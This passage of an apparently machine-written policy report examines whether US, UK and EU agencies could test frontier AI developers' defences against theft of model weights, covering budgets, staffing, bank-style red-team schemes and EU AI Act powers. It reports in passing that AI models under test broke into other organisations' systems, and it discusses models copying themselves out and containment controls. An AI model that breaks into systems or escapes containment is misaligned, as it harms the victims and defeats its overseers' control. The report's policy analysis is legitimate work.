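CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years (Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). A House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, but that estimate is for CAISI's work on models and standards, not for testing companies' defences.

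The White House removed one CAISI director in April 2026 after four days in the job, and his successor resigned within months. The head of NIST is now acting director, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, and the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. The centre is small, so losing them would matter a lot.

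### Who has which skills?

A full assessment needs at least six kinds of expertise, and no single agency is known to have them all.

| Skill | Who is known to have it? | What seems to be missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Company networks and cloud accounts | CISA, NSA | Mainly enough people |
| Accelerators (the chips that train AI) and servers | NSA hardware experts; national laboratories, which run supercomputers | Public evidence of anyone testing a lab's hardware |
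| AI training systems | CAISI, for models; national laboratories, for large computers | A team that has attacked a commercial training cluster |
| Insider threats | FBI; the Pentagon's inspectors of cleared contractors | A routine role at labs without classified work |
| Physical entry | CISA, for site surveys; FBI, for secret searches with court approval | A team that tests AI data centres by breaking in |
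| Foreign tradecraft | NSA, CIA, FBI | Willingness to reveal the best methods in a test |

CISA's physical security experience is mostly in surveys. In 2024 it reported having done nearly 1,300 physical security assessments for election bodies since January 2023, along with more than 700 cyber assessments. Surveyors can find a broken lock or a badly placed camera, but a survey doesn't test whether a guard would let in a stranger with a convincing fake badge.

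Expertise in AI training systems is probably the hardest skill to find. A cluster saves copies of a model's weights during training and moves them between thousands of chips and several storage systems. A tester who doesn't know how this works could spend weeks attacking the main copy and miss an older one that nobody guards. Most people who know these systems well work at the labs. Of the US agencies, CAISI comes closest to having this expertise. Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but they specialize in evaluating models rather than breaking into networks.

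### How many people would it take?

Existing tests and rules suggest the minimum time and staff an assessment would need. CISA spent three months on a red-team test that it described in 2024. EU rules for testing financial companies require at least 12 weeks of active attack and an outside team of at least a manager and two testers. A test of that size would be a sensible start for an AI lab, but it would be much smaller than an attack a state could mount.

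The estimate below compares such a test with a larger one. The larger team has 12 people, two for each skill in the table above, and attacks for twice as long. Both tests include three months for preparation and reporting, and each person works ten months a year, allowing for leave and training. All these figures are assumptions except the smaller team's size and the length of its attack.

| | Bank-style test | State-grade test |
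|---|---|---|
| Team | 3 people | 12 people |
| Attack | 3 months | 6 months |
| Preparation and reporting | 3 months | 3 months |
| Staff-months for one developer | 18 | 108 |
| Staff-months for five developers, once a year | 90 | 540 |
| Full-time staff needed | 9 | 54 |
| Cost at $300,000 per person per year | $2.7 million | $16.2 million |

Nine people is a small number for CISA, and even 54 is only about an eighth of the 400 it plans to hire. But these people would need rare skills, and most would need high-level clearances. Nevo's proposed quarterly exercises would take 36 people even at the smaller size.

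The work would also displace other tests. CISA's budget figures imply that an ordinary penetration test costs about $80,000. At that rate, bank-style tests of five labs would cost as much as 34 ordinary ones. That is manageable if CISA does 400 tests a year, but it is about a fifth of its capacity if it does 160. State-grade tests would cost as much as 200 ordinary ones. Water utilities that lost their free tests might reasonably object to free tests for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

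The state-grade programme would cost more than CAISI's annual appropriation. The NSA could presumably find 54 skilled people, but outsiders can't tell what work those people would have to stop doing.

### Pay, clearances and AI tools

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. The administration has done little to narrow the gap at CISA. Its budget request includes no pay rise for civilian staff at the Department of Homeland Security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026), and would cut CISA's fund for cybersecurity pay incentives by $18 million. CISA says it will keep the incentives for people with unusually high or unique qualifications, which could include AI specialists.

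But Nextgov/FCW reported in 2025 that some former NSA staff were struggling to find work because the market was crowded and their specialised skills didn't match what companies wanted. These people could be good candidates for a lab-testing team, and those who left recently might get security clearance faster than people new to government.

AI tools let a small team do more, as the 2026 break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic showed. Andersen expects AI to change the minimum skills that CISA looks for in recruits (MeriTalk's *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees*).

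The savings would be smaller for a full assessment. If AI tools halved the work of the four people in the larger team who cover networks and training systems, the total for five developers would fall from 540 staff-months to 450. The tools would do little to help testers get past a guard or recruit an insider. Somebody also has to fix the flaws the tools find. Newsroom America reports that many of November's computer outages appeared to come from companies and agencies rushing to patch flaws that AI had uncovered.

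If CISA used Anthropic's model to test OpenAI's security, and accessed it through Anthropic's ordinary service, it would be sending details of OpenAI's weaknesses to a rival. To avoid this, CISA would need to run the model in a government environment or use an open-weight model.

### Borrowing the capacity

Kratsios suggests that industry experts do "tours of duty" at CAISI. The US Tech Force, a programme that brings private-sector engineers into government, could help recruit them. Executive Order 14409 told the federal personnel office to expand the programme's cybersecurity hiring by 1 August 2026, though the Federal Register text makes this subject to available funds. The White House says the Tech Force has hired nearly 500 engineers in less than a year, but that figure isn't limited to cybersecurity.

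Using secondees to test labs creates a serious conflict of interest. An engineer on leave from Anthropic shouldn't inspect Anthropic, and the other four labs wouldn't want a competitor's employee in their networks. A secondee's ties to a lab can also cause political problems. In April the White House removed CAISI's director, a former Anthropic researcher, and Transformer says the decision was partly due to the administration's hostility to the company. Secondees would be more useful for designing the tests and teaching government staff how training systems work.

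Federally funded research centres look better suited to running model tests than to checking the NSA's, the role Liu proposes for them. They have security-cleared staff and can generally pay more than the civil service. Sandia's red team and the Energy Department's supercomputer specialists could fill some of the gaps in expertise on hardware and training systems. Using these centres would help with hiring more than with the budget, because an agency would still have to pay for their time.

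Accredited private testers could supply most of the remaining labour, as they do for British banks. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license private organisations to audit models. Developers would have to hire one of them, but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. A similar licence could cover break-in tests. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can currently limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. The supervising agency would therefore need to approve the scope of each test and receive the full report directly from the testers.

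If private testers filled ten of the twelve places on a state-grade team, the agency would need to supply 90 staff-months a year for five labs, as many as it would need to run all the bank-style tests itself. The two government members could bring classified knowledge of foreign methods. The developers could pay for the private testers, which would also address the water utility's complaint.

### What is feasible now?

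With their current staff, the NSA and the FBI can warn labs about particular threats, and the NSA, CISA and NIST can write a security standard. CISA could also run tests like those used on banks at one or two labs that volunteer. This would occupy two to four people for a year, and NSA specialists could spend a few weeks helping to plan each test.

Congress or the labs would have to provide new money for annual state-grade tests of all five developers, a permanent team that understands AI training systems, and a site for testing chips and servers. A compulsory scheme would cost even more, because the agency would also need lawyers, inspectors to check repairs, and staff to handle appeals.

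Even with more money, CISA couldn't build a team quickly. Mullin expected rebuilding the agency to take about 12 months, possibly longer, after the Senate confirms a new director. If Congress provided the money in early 2027, state-grade tests probably couldn't begin before 2028. Michael LoSapio, Trump's nominee for director, said at his confirmation hearing on 19 November that he would first analyse the gaps in CISA's capabilities and return to the Senate if it needed funds, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*.

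## Could the UK's NCSC and AI Security Institute assess developers?

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute could both assess a developer that agreed to it, but neither can compel a developer to take part without a new law. The NCSC knows how states break into networks and has clear legal authority to help companies, while the Institute knows how AI models work and already deals with the leading developers. A good assessment would need both kinds of knowledge.

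### What each body may do

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* gives GCHQ two functions. It can monitor or interfere with communications and equipment, but only for national security, certain economic interests or the fight against serious crime. It can also give "advice and assistance" on protecting information, and since 2017 it has been able to offer this help to any organisation or person it considers appropriate, "in the United Kingdom or elsewhere".

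The NCSC could therefore help Anthropic in San Francisco, whereas the NSA offers its free services only to companies with military business. "Assistance" probably includes a simulated break-in the company has requested. But this part of the act contains no power to enter a company's network, demand its records or fine it. With the company's consent, testers would comply with the Computer Misuse Act 1990, Britain's main law against hacking, but customers' messages and suppliers' machines would raise much the same problems as in the United States. Foreign customers might also object to GCHQ for the same reasons they might object to the NSA.

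The AI Security Institute is a government research body without statutory powers, so it can test only what companies let it test. A ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website of parliamentary records, said that the Institute focuses on serious risks such as the use of AI to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud. These risks come from the use of models rather than their theft, although the name the Institute adopted in February 2025, replacing "AI Safety Institute", could suggest that it checks labs' defences.

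The Institute had about 100 staff in May 2026, some of them from the intelligence agencies, and £360 million in government funding, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The October budget added £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). This funding is generous compared with CAISI's, but the Institute would still need to hire people who can break into company networks. The NCSC has such people, but they are busy. It dealt with more than 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, twice as many as the year before, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*.

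### What the Institute's agreements cover

The Institute's published work with developers is mainly about their models. Its red team tries to bypass a model's safeguards and then tells the company how it did so. The Indian Express reports that the team recently took about six hours to get hacking tips from a new version of ChatGPT. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work of this kind with Anthropic and OpenAI. "Model security" here means how well a model's safeguards withstand manipulation, so a developer could improve it while leaving its office network open to intruders.

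Google DeepMind, the London-based AI developer owned by Google's parent company, has the broadest published agreement. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) is a statement of "shared intent" about AI opportunities and security. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research agreement, under which the company and the Institute share data and ideas and publish together. Their initial topics include monitoring a model's written reasoning and AI's effects on the economy. Google DeepMind (2025) also lists the social and emotional effects of AI. Research on these topics wouldn't require the Institute to inspect the company's defences.

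It is not publicly clear whether either body has examined a developer's own security. The NCSC could have done so privately, and the developer would have good reason not to disclose it.

In January 2026 the Institute, the NCSC and the science department began a research programme on protecting AI infrastructure from threats including model theft, according to the trade association techUK (2026). In a call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, the UK government asks companies how they assess risks to the confidentiality and integrity of model weights, and invites ideas for technical pilots. The answers might help in writing a standard, but companies don't have to respond or prove that their answers are true. The government would learn much more from a pilot in which NCSC testers tried to copy a dummy set of weights.

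### Who wants them to have more power

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* cites reports that the resulting bill would have made companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and moved the AI Security Institute to arm's length from ministers. Leading developers had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights. The bill might therefore have legally required them to protect those weights, but ministers never introduced it.

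The LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposes a law that would ban the pursuit of AI smarter than people and make the AI Security Institute the regulator. To enforce the ban, the Institute would have to monitor what companies were training. Inspectors might enter data centres, but they would look for banned research rather than poor security.

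The House of Commons committee that covers business and science made a more detailed proposal in November 2026. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the Institute. The regulator could require independent verification of developers' safety claims, halt risky training and block a model's release. The Institute would provide technical evidence.

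Keeping the regulator separate from the Institute would let the Institute keep advising developers without having to defend in court what it learned in confidence. But the regulator would need people who understand frontier models, and would compete for them with both the Institute and the labs.

The committee found ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, including insufficient controls on training, internal use and "containment", which means keeping a model within its intended systems. Containment overlaps with protection against theft, because limiting large outgoing transfers makes it harder both for a model to copy itself elsewhere and for a spy to steal it. But an inspector checking only containment could miss the risk of an engineer being bribed to steal the model, so the bill would need to mention theft explicitly.

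Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK* reports that Lord Tarassenko put forward three amendments to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, all on statutory powers for the Institute. Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience because he thinks the bill leaves out too much of the economy. Ministers rejected a single regulator.

The campaign group ControlAI has backed emergency powers instead. An amendment from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The power would be of little use against theft, because shutting down a developer's system would not disable a stolen copy of the model.

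Applying the four questions to the main proposals gives this picture, with the government's own offer for comparison:

| Proposal | Who would assess? | Under what legal authority? | With what capacity? | Could the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bill reportedly planned after the 2024 election | The Institute, at arm's length from ministers; its inspection role unclear | A new law | The Institute's existing expertise | It would be bound by its commitments; unclear for tests |
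| LabourList article | The Institute, as regulator | A new law | The Institute's existing expertise | No |
| Commons committee | Independent verifiers, under a new regulator | A new law | Evidence from the Institute; the regulator would have to recruit | No, for designated high-risk systems |
| Government offer of November 2026 | The Institute, for models | Agreement with the company | The Institute's expanded budget | Yes |

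These proposals make little use of the NCSC, although it knows the most about foreign spies. The proposals focus mainly on the harm AI might do.

### How the government has responded

Ministers have become more open to legislation without committing to a frontier AI bill. In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked about compulsory independent assessments of AI with dangerous hacking abilities. He replied that most AI should be regulated where people use it, and that the Institute's job was to build evidence (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In July he told MPs that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

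By October, after AI agents had broken into several organisations, Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans gave regulators no extra powers, set no dates and required nothing of developers. A week after the speech, the government tabled an amendment to the cyber bill that would help it learn how AI-related incidents happen. The amendment doesn't settle Polo's complaint, because detailed rules would come later, after consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

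Prime Minister Andy Burnham went a little further on 30 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles that he wants the G20 countries to adopt in 2027, including that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. He offered companies the Institute's help with evaluating their models, but didn't announce a power to make them accept it or an examination of the companies' own security.

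The Institute plans to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated AI research and managing risk. Inc. Russia, summarising the Institute's letter to Burnham, reports that outsiders often can't check whether developers keep to their own limits. Voluntary standards would give an assessor criteria to measure developers against, but wouldn't require developers to give the assessor access.

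Sobel also introduced a private member's bill in September. ControlAI drafted the bill, which would ban superintelligent AI and restrict the means of building it. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, it was unlikely to get far without government support. By early December the government had introduced no frontier AI bill of its own.

The reorganisation of government departments may also slow progress. Burnham's government abolished the science department, and the cyber bill went to the culture and digital department. A parliamentary letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), is addressed to Narayan at the Cabinet Office and the business department. A scheme that combined AI testing with cyber inspection would need all of these departments to agree.

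### What the cyber rules would require of a developer

In September 2024 the government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure. Operators could expect more government support, including from the NCSC during an incident, but the designation placed no new legal duties on them. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add such duties. It was still before Parliament in early December 2026, and its data-centre rules would take effect only through later regulations.

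The bill would cover data centres with a computing load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the operator uses the site only for its own work, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise them using powers in 2018 regulations, which let a regulator inspect an essential service or appoint someone else to do it. Operators would have to report serious incidents within 24 hours and submit a full report after 72. The worst breaches could cost them £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

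How much of this affected a frontier developer would depend on how it used the site:

- A developer that ran a large training cluster in its own British data centre would be covered as the operator, and Ofcom could inspect the site.
- If it rented space, the duties would fall mainly on the landlord, who may have no access to the software that guards the weights.
- If it served British customers from abroad, the data-centre rules probably wouldn't apply. A regulator might still designate it as a "critical supplier" if, say, hospitals came to depend on its model.

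A developer's model weights could be stolen even if the operator it rents from followed the rules, because the rules are mainly meant to keep essential services secure and running. An inspector might check the power supply, the locks and the operator's network without testing whether one of the developer's employees could copy a model.

BCLP's *Meeting the cyber security challenge* explains that ministers would also be able to issue national security directions. A direction might go further than an ordinary inspection, perhaps even requiring a test at a particular data centre. But directions would be a poor basis for routine assessment because they are better suited to specific threats.

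The government's AI cyber security code of practice, published in January 2025, deals with developers more directly. Its 13 principles include protecting models and other assets, securing infrastructure, and having independent specialists test AI systems. The science department based the code on NCSC guidelines. The government expected the code to help developers stand out from competitors, according to *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, its consultation on an earlier version. The code is voluntary, so a developer that ignores it risks only losing some business.

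### CBEST: how Britain tests its banks

The Bank of England has run a scheme called CBEST since 2014 to find out whether important financial companies can withstand realistic attacks. Private companies do the testing, and the regulators supervise it. A test takes most of a year and works roughly like this:

1. The regulator asks a bank to take part. They agree which services matter most, such as payments, and which computer systems support them.
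2. The bank sets up a small group to control the test. Nobody else there knows about it, so the bank's defenders behave as they normally would.
3. The bank hires two accredited teams, one for threat intelligence and one for the attack. An industry body called CREST handles the accreditation.
4. The intelligence team studies the bank as a criminal or foreign spy would. It looks for leaked passwords, talkative employees and exposed systems, then writes scenarios based on real attackers. The NCSC can comment on the scenarios.
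5. The second team attacks the bank's live systems using those scenarios. The control group can stop the test if it threatens real customers.
6. The testers, the bank and the regulator review how far the attack got and how well the defenders responded.
7. The bank writes a plan to fix the weaknesses, and its supervisors check that it does so. The Bank of England publishes general lessons without naming anyone.

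The test produces a list of fixes and has no pass mark or certificate, so banks have less reason to treat it as a formality.

Much of this would transfer well to AI. The developer would pay for most of the work, so the state would need only a few specialists. The agreed target could be to copy the weights or to change the training code without being noticed. The NCSC could use classified knowledge to improve the scenarios without having to reveal all of it to the testers. The Institute could tell the testers where a training cluster stores its copies of the weights.

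CBEST depends on regulators' power over banks. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority authorise banks to do business, see their internal records and can order an independent expert's report. A bank that declined a test or left faults unrepaired would still have to answer to them. A developer that did the same with the AI Security Institute could carry on as before. An AI version of CBEST without a regulator would still be useful to labs that volunteered, but it couldn't make them finish the repairs.

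CBEST scenarios can include state attackers, but accredited commercial testers working for a few months can't reproduce a state's top-priority operation. A CBEST-style test would therefore suit the middle levels of RAND's scale. To test security near SL5, the NCSC would have to lend its own staff, or at least design attacks for others to carry out.

Testers might also struggle to avoid conflicts of interest. Many banks need testing, so a testing company can afford to lose one as a client. But there are only about five frontier developers, and a tester may depend on one developer's AI tools to attack another. The regulator should therefore approve the choice of testers. The small number of developers would also make anonymity harder to keep, as it would in CISA's public reports.

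The quickest way to try this would be to add a test to one of the Institute's voluntary agreements. Google DeepMind is the obvious candidate because it is based in London.

### What if the weights are abroad?

Google DeepMind is also the clearest example of the limits of British power. Its headquarters and many of its researchers are in London, but its parent, Alphabet, is American. There is no clear public account of where the company keeps the weights of its Gemini models. Google serves customers from data centres in many countries, so there are probably several copies, at least some of them outside Britain.

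Parliament could require the British business to let inspectors examine its offices, staff vetting and internal user accounts, wherever the weights were stored. Those inspections would cover much of what a spy wants, because unpublished techniques are in researchers' heads, messages and code, and a thief with a London engineer's login might be able to reach weights on another continent.

Testers following the same route would soon reach machines in the United States. The British company's permission might not be enough there, and the testers would need the agreement of whichever Google company controlled the servers. The American anti-hacking law exempts the authorised work of US intelligence agencies, but not that of GCHQ. It would be safer for the British team to stop at an agreed point and let an American agency, or Google's own staff, continue.

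Britain has less power over Anthropic and OpenAI because they are based in the United States. It could make security tests a condition of selling models to British customers. A company might accept, or it might withdraw its newest model from the country, leaving ministers to decide whether they could do without it. Britain's threat to block sales is less credible because the government plans to use frontier AI to find flaws in its own systems.

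A developer's own government may also object. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the Institute until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The Institute said Anthropic had told it that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Five months earlier, the Institute had been the only non-American government body to test the original Mythos.

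Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that access had resumed by mid-October and that the Institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the episode suggests that Washington may tell even a willing company to refuse an assessment. An American administration that hesitated to share a model might hesitate even more to let a foreign agency list a US lab's weaknesses. A joint assessment with the NSA, GCHQ's closest partner, would probably be easier to negotiate than a purely British one.

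### Canada and Australia

Canadian law already allows something close to an invited test. Under the Communications Security Establishment Act of 2019, Canada's signals intelligence agency can access a private company's network and collect information from it to help protect the network. The government must first designate the network as important, the owner must ask in writing, and both a minister and an independent commissioner must approve. The Act is clearer than the British wording about "assistance", and it expressly covers the information that the agency collects along the way.

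In May 2026, Australia's government agreed to share information with Britain about AI risks and good testing practice, under a memorandum between the two countries' AI institutes. The Australian institute was still being set up at the time, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Like the British agreements with developers, the memorandum covers AI systems rather than the defences of the companies that build them.

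Australia's infrastructure law is much stronger. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, ministers can declare certain assets, potentially including data centres, to be "systems of national significance". The home affairs department can then order the operator to have its vulnerabilities assessed, and can send its own officials to do the work if the operator can't or won't. The leading developers train their models elsewhere, so the law would cover few of their most valuable systems today. But a developer that built a large training site in Australia could face a compulsory assessment that neither Britain nor the United States can currently impose.

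## Who checks the EU's cybersecurity duty for the most capable models?

The European Commission's AI Office checks whether developers meet the duty. A developer that sells a covered model in the EU must answer the office's questions, and the office can demand access to the model, including its weights and the machines that host it. The office probably has no right to enter a developer's buildings or attack its network to test the defences. Its publicly known security checks have so far been written questions.

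### The duty and the models it covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". Article 55(1)(d) requires these developers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the July 2026 changes left this duty as it was. The Act's preamble mentions model theft and accidental leaks, and suggests securing algorithms and servers as well as model weights.

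The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, though the Commission is reviewing that figure. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Models on sale before the duty began have until August 2027 to comply, so a developer may have to comply for its newest model but not yet for an older one.

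It is less clear whether the duty covers a model that isn't on the market yet. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before that point. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that some experts therefore think the Act doesn't apply to this summer's incidents, in which models under test broke into other organisations' systems. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

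A theft could raise the same dispute, because a developer could argue that the Act did not require it to protect a model still in development. The Commission would also find it harder to show an effect on the EU market if a thief copied the model from a data centre in Texas than if an escaped model attacked a European company.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The word "adequate" is too vague for an assessor to test a company against, but the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission released it on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

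The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) asks a developer to start with a "Security Goal" that states which attackers it means to withstand. The goal must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The first two groups are roughly the attackers covered by RAND's SL3. The goal must cover state attackers only if the developer expects them. A leading lab could hardly claim not to expect them, since American officials have warned publicly about Chinese spying on AI companies. But the developer writes its own goal, so an assessor might have to argue about it before looking at any defences.

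The developer then adopts a list of measures, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. They include:

- keeping a register of every device and location that holds the weights, and encrypting them
- limiting which people and programs can reach the weights, and how fast data can leave
- checking the backgrounds of staff who could get access to the weights
- isolating models so that they can't copy themselves out
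- checking training data for signs of tampering.

The last measure deals with sabotage, which RAND left out of its levels. The list gives less protection to unpublished training techniques, because its most specific measures protect weights. It sensibly exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model.

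The chapter also calls for security reviews by outsiders and frequent red-teaming, but only "as appropriate", which leaves the developer a lot of freedom over how often and how hard its defences are tested. Nobody from a government has to take part. The developer must report its security goal and defences to the AI Office, and explain how far they follow international standards or guidance such as RAND's study. If somebody steals the weights, the developer should make a first report within five days of learning of it.

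The code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48, a news site. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Meta is still bound by the legal duty for any model that qualifies, and must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Signing does not prove that a developer complies. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July changes, says that such codes have "limited legal effect". Following the code does not give a developer a presumption of compliance, whereas following a formal European standard would, so far as the standard covers the duty.

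### The Commission's powers, step by step

1. **Ask for information.** Under Article 91, the Commission can request the developer's documents and anything else it needs to judge compliance. It must give a purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. **Evaluate the model.** Under Article 92, the AI Office can examine a model if the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It first consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do the work itself or the Commission can appoint independent experts.
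3. **Require changes.** Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk, or make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding.
4. **Impose a fine.** The maximum for inadequate security is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a wire report. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million.

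The third step has a gap. Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the security duty. The Commission can fine a developer for poor security. But to make the developer encrypt a forgotten backup, the Commission would apparently first need an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission could also restrict or withdraw the model, which seems excessive for one unencrypted backup. The omission of Article 55 may be a drafting mistake, but legislators didn't correct it in July.

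The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) later set out detailed rules. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a violation. In ordinary cases, the developer gets at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, and the Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine.

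### Can the AI Office test a developer's network?

*Article 92*, as published online by the European Commission, allows evaluations "of the general-purpose AI model concerned" to assess, among other purposes, whether the developer meets its obligations, which include the cybersecurity duty. The Commission can request access through an API, which lets other software send questions to the model, or through other technical means. This access extends to source code, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes it as the most significant part of the evaluation power.

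Under the implementing regulation, "access" can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* described the draft rules as a power to "access and inspect" models, including their hosting infrastructure.

On that reading, an evaluator could log in as an ordinary engineer, check which copies of the weights that engineer can reach, and try to move a dummy file to see whether anybody notices. This would resemble the "assumed-breach" test that CISA ran at an American water utility. No US agency can currently require a lab to undergo such a test.

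But the power covers only the infrastructure that hosts the model, which probably excludes the sales and office software through which Cathedral got into Anthropic's data. It also relies on the developer to provide access, whereas a red team tries to get in without help. An implementing regulation can only fill in the details of Article 92, so if the Commission used it to justify a simulated attack on a whole company, the developer could reasonably ask an EU court to decide whether the Act allows that.

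The July 2026 amendments make a right of entry look even less likely. A new Article 75a lets AI Office staff enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question employees and seal rooms. It applies to certain AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer has built on its own model. The articles on models contain no similar power, even though the legislators included one for these systems.

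The AI Office might still learn about a lab's security while inspecting its chatbot. It can use what it finds for any purpose of the Act, so evidence that model weights are badly protected might support a case under Article 55. However, the inspection would have to concern a duty that applies to the chatbot, and a court might object if that duty were only a pretext for examining the lab's security. The Office can also only inspect premises in the EU, and the leading American developers do most of their training elsewhere.

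An evaluation could itself create security problems. The Commission can require a developer to switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to keep the evaluation confidential. Those logs also help a lab detect theft, and an assessor would want to check that they work. Experts with access to the weights would also become targets for spies. The regulation requires these experts to keep appropriate security protocols, but doesn't set a security level comparable to RAND's.

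### The questions sent in August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. According to Mondaq, there were two sets of requests. In one, the Office asked how developers protect their models against "physical, human and AI-related risks", how outsiders evaluate the models, and how the developers monitor them after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

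According to Mondaq, more than 30 companies received the copyright requests, though some reports give the impression that this many received questions about security. The Commission hasn't published a list of recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies received requests.

Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 91, which governs models, the developer "shall supply" the information, and Mondaq also calls the requests legally binding. The new rules for AI systems let a company ignore a "simple" request, but Article 91 has no such exception.

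In July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the break-ins by their models before disclosing these publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office later judged the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

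On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had answered the first requests and had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that a formal investigation was possible, though she didn't announce one.

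The follow-up questions covered models escaping but not infiltration by spies. The August questions were broader, and a good answer to them would describe defences against both. But the Commission hasn't published the answers, so outsiders can't tell whether it asked for something as specific as the register of weight copies or the last red-team report.

The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, and is discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would help it evaluate the models' capabilities, but not test a developer's defences.

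### Where the cyber agencies fit

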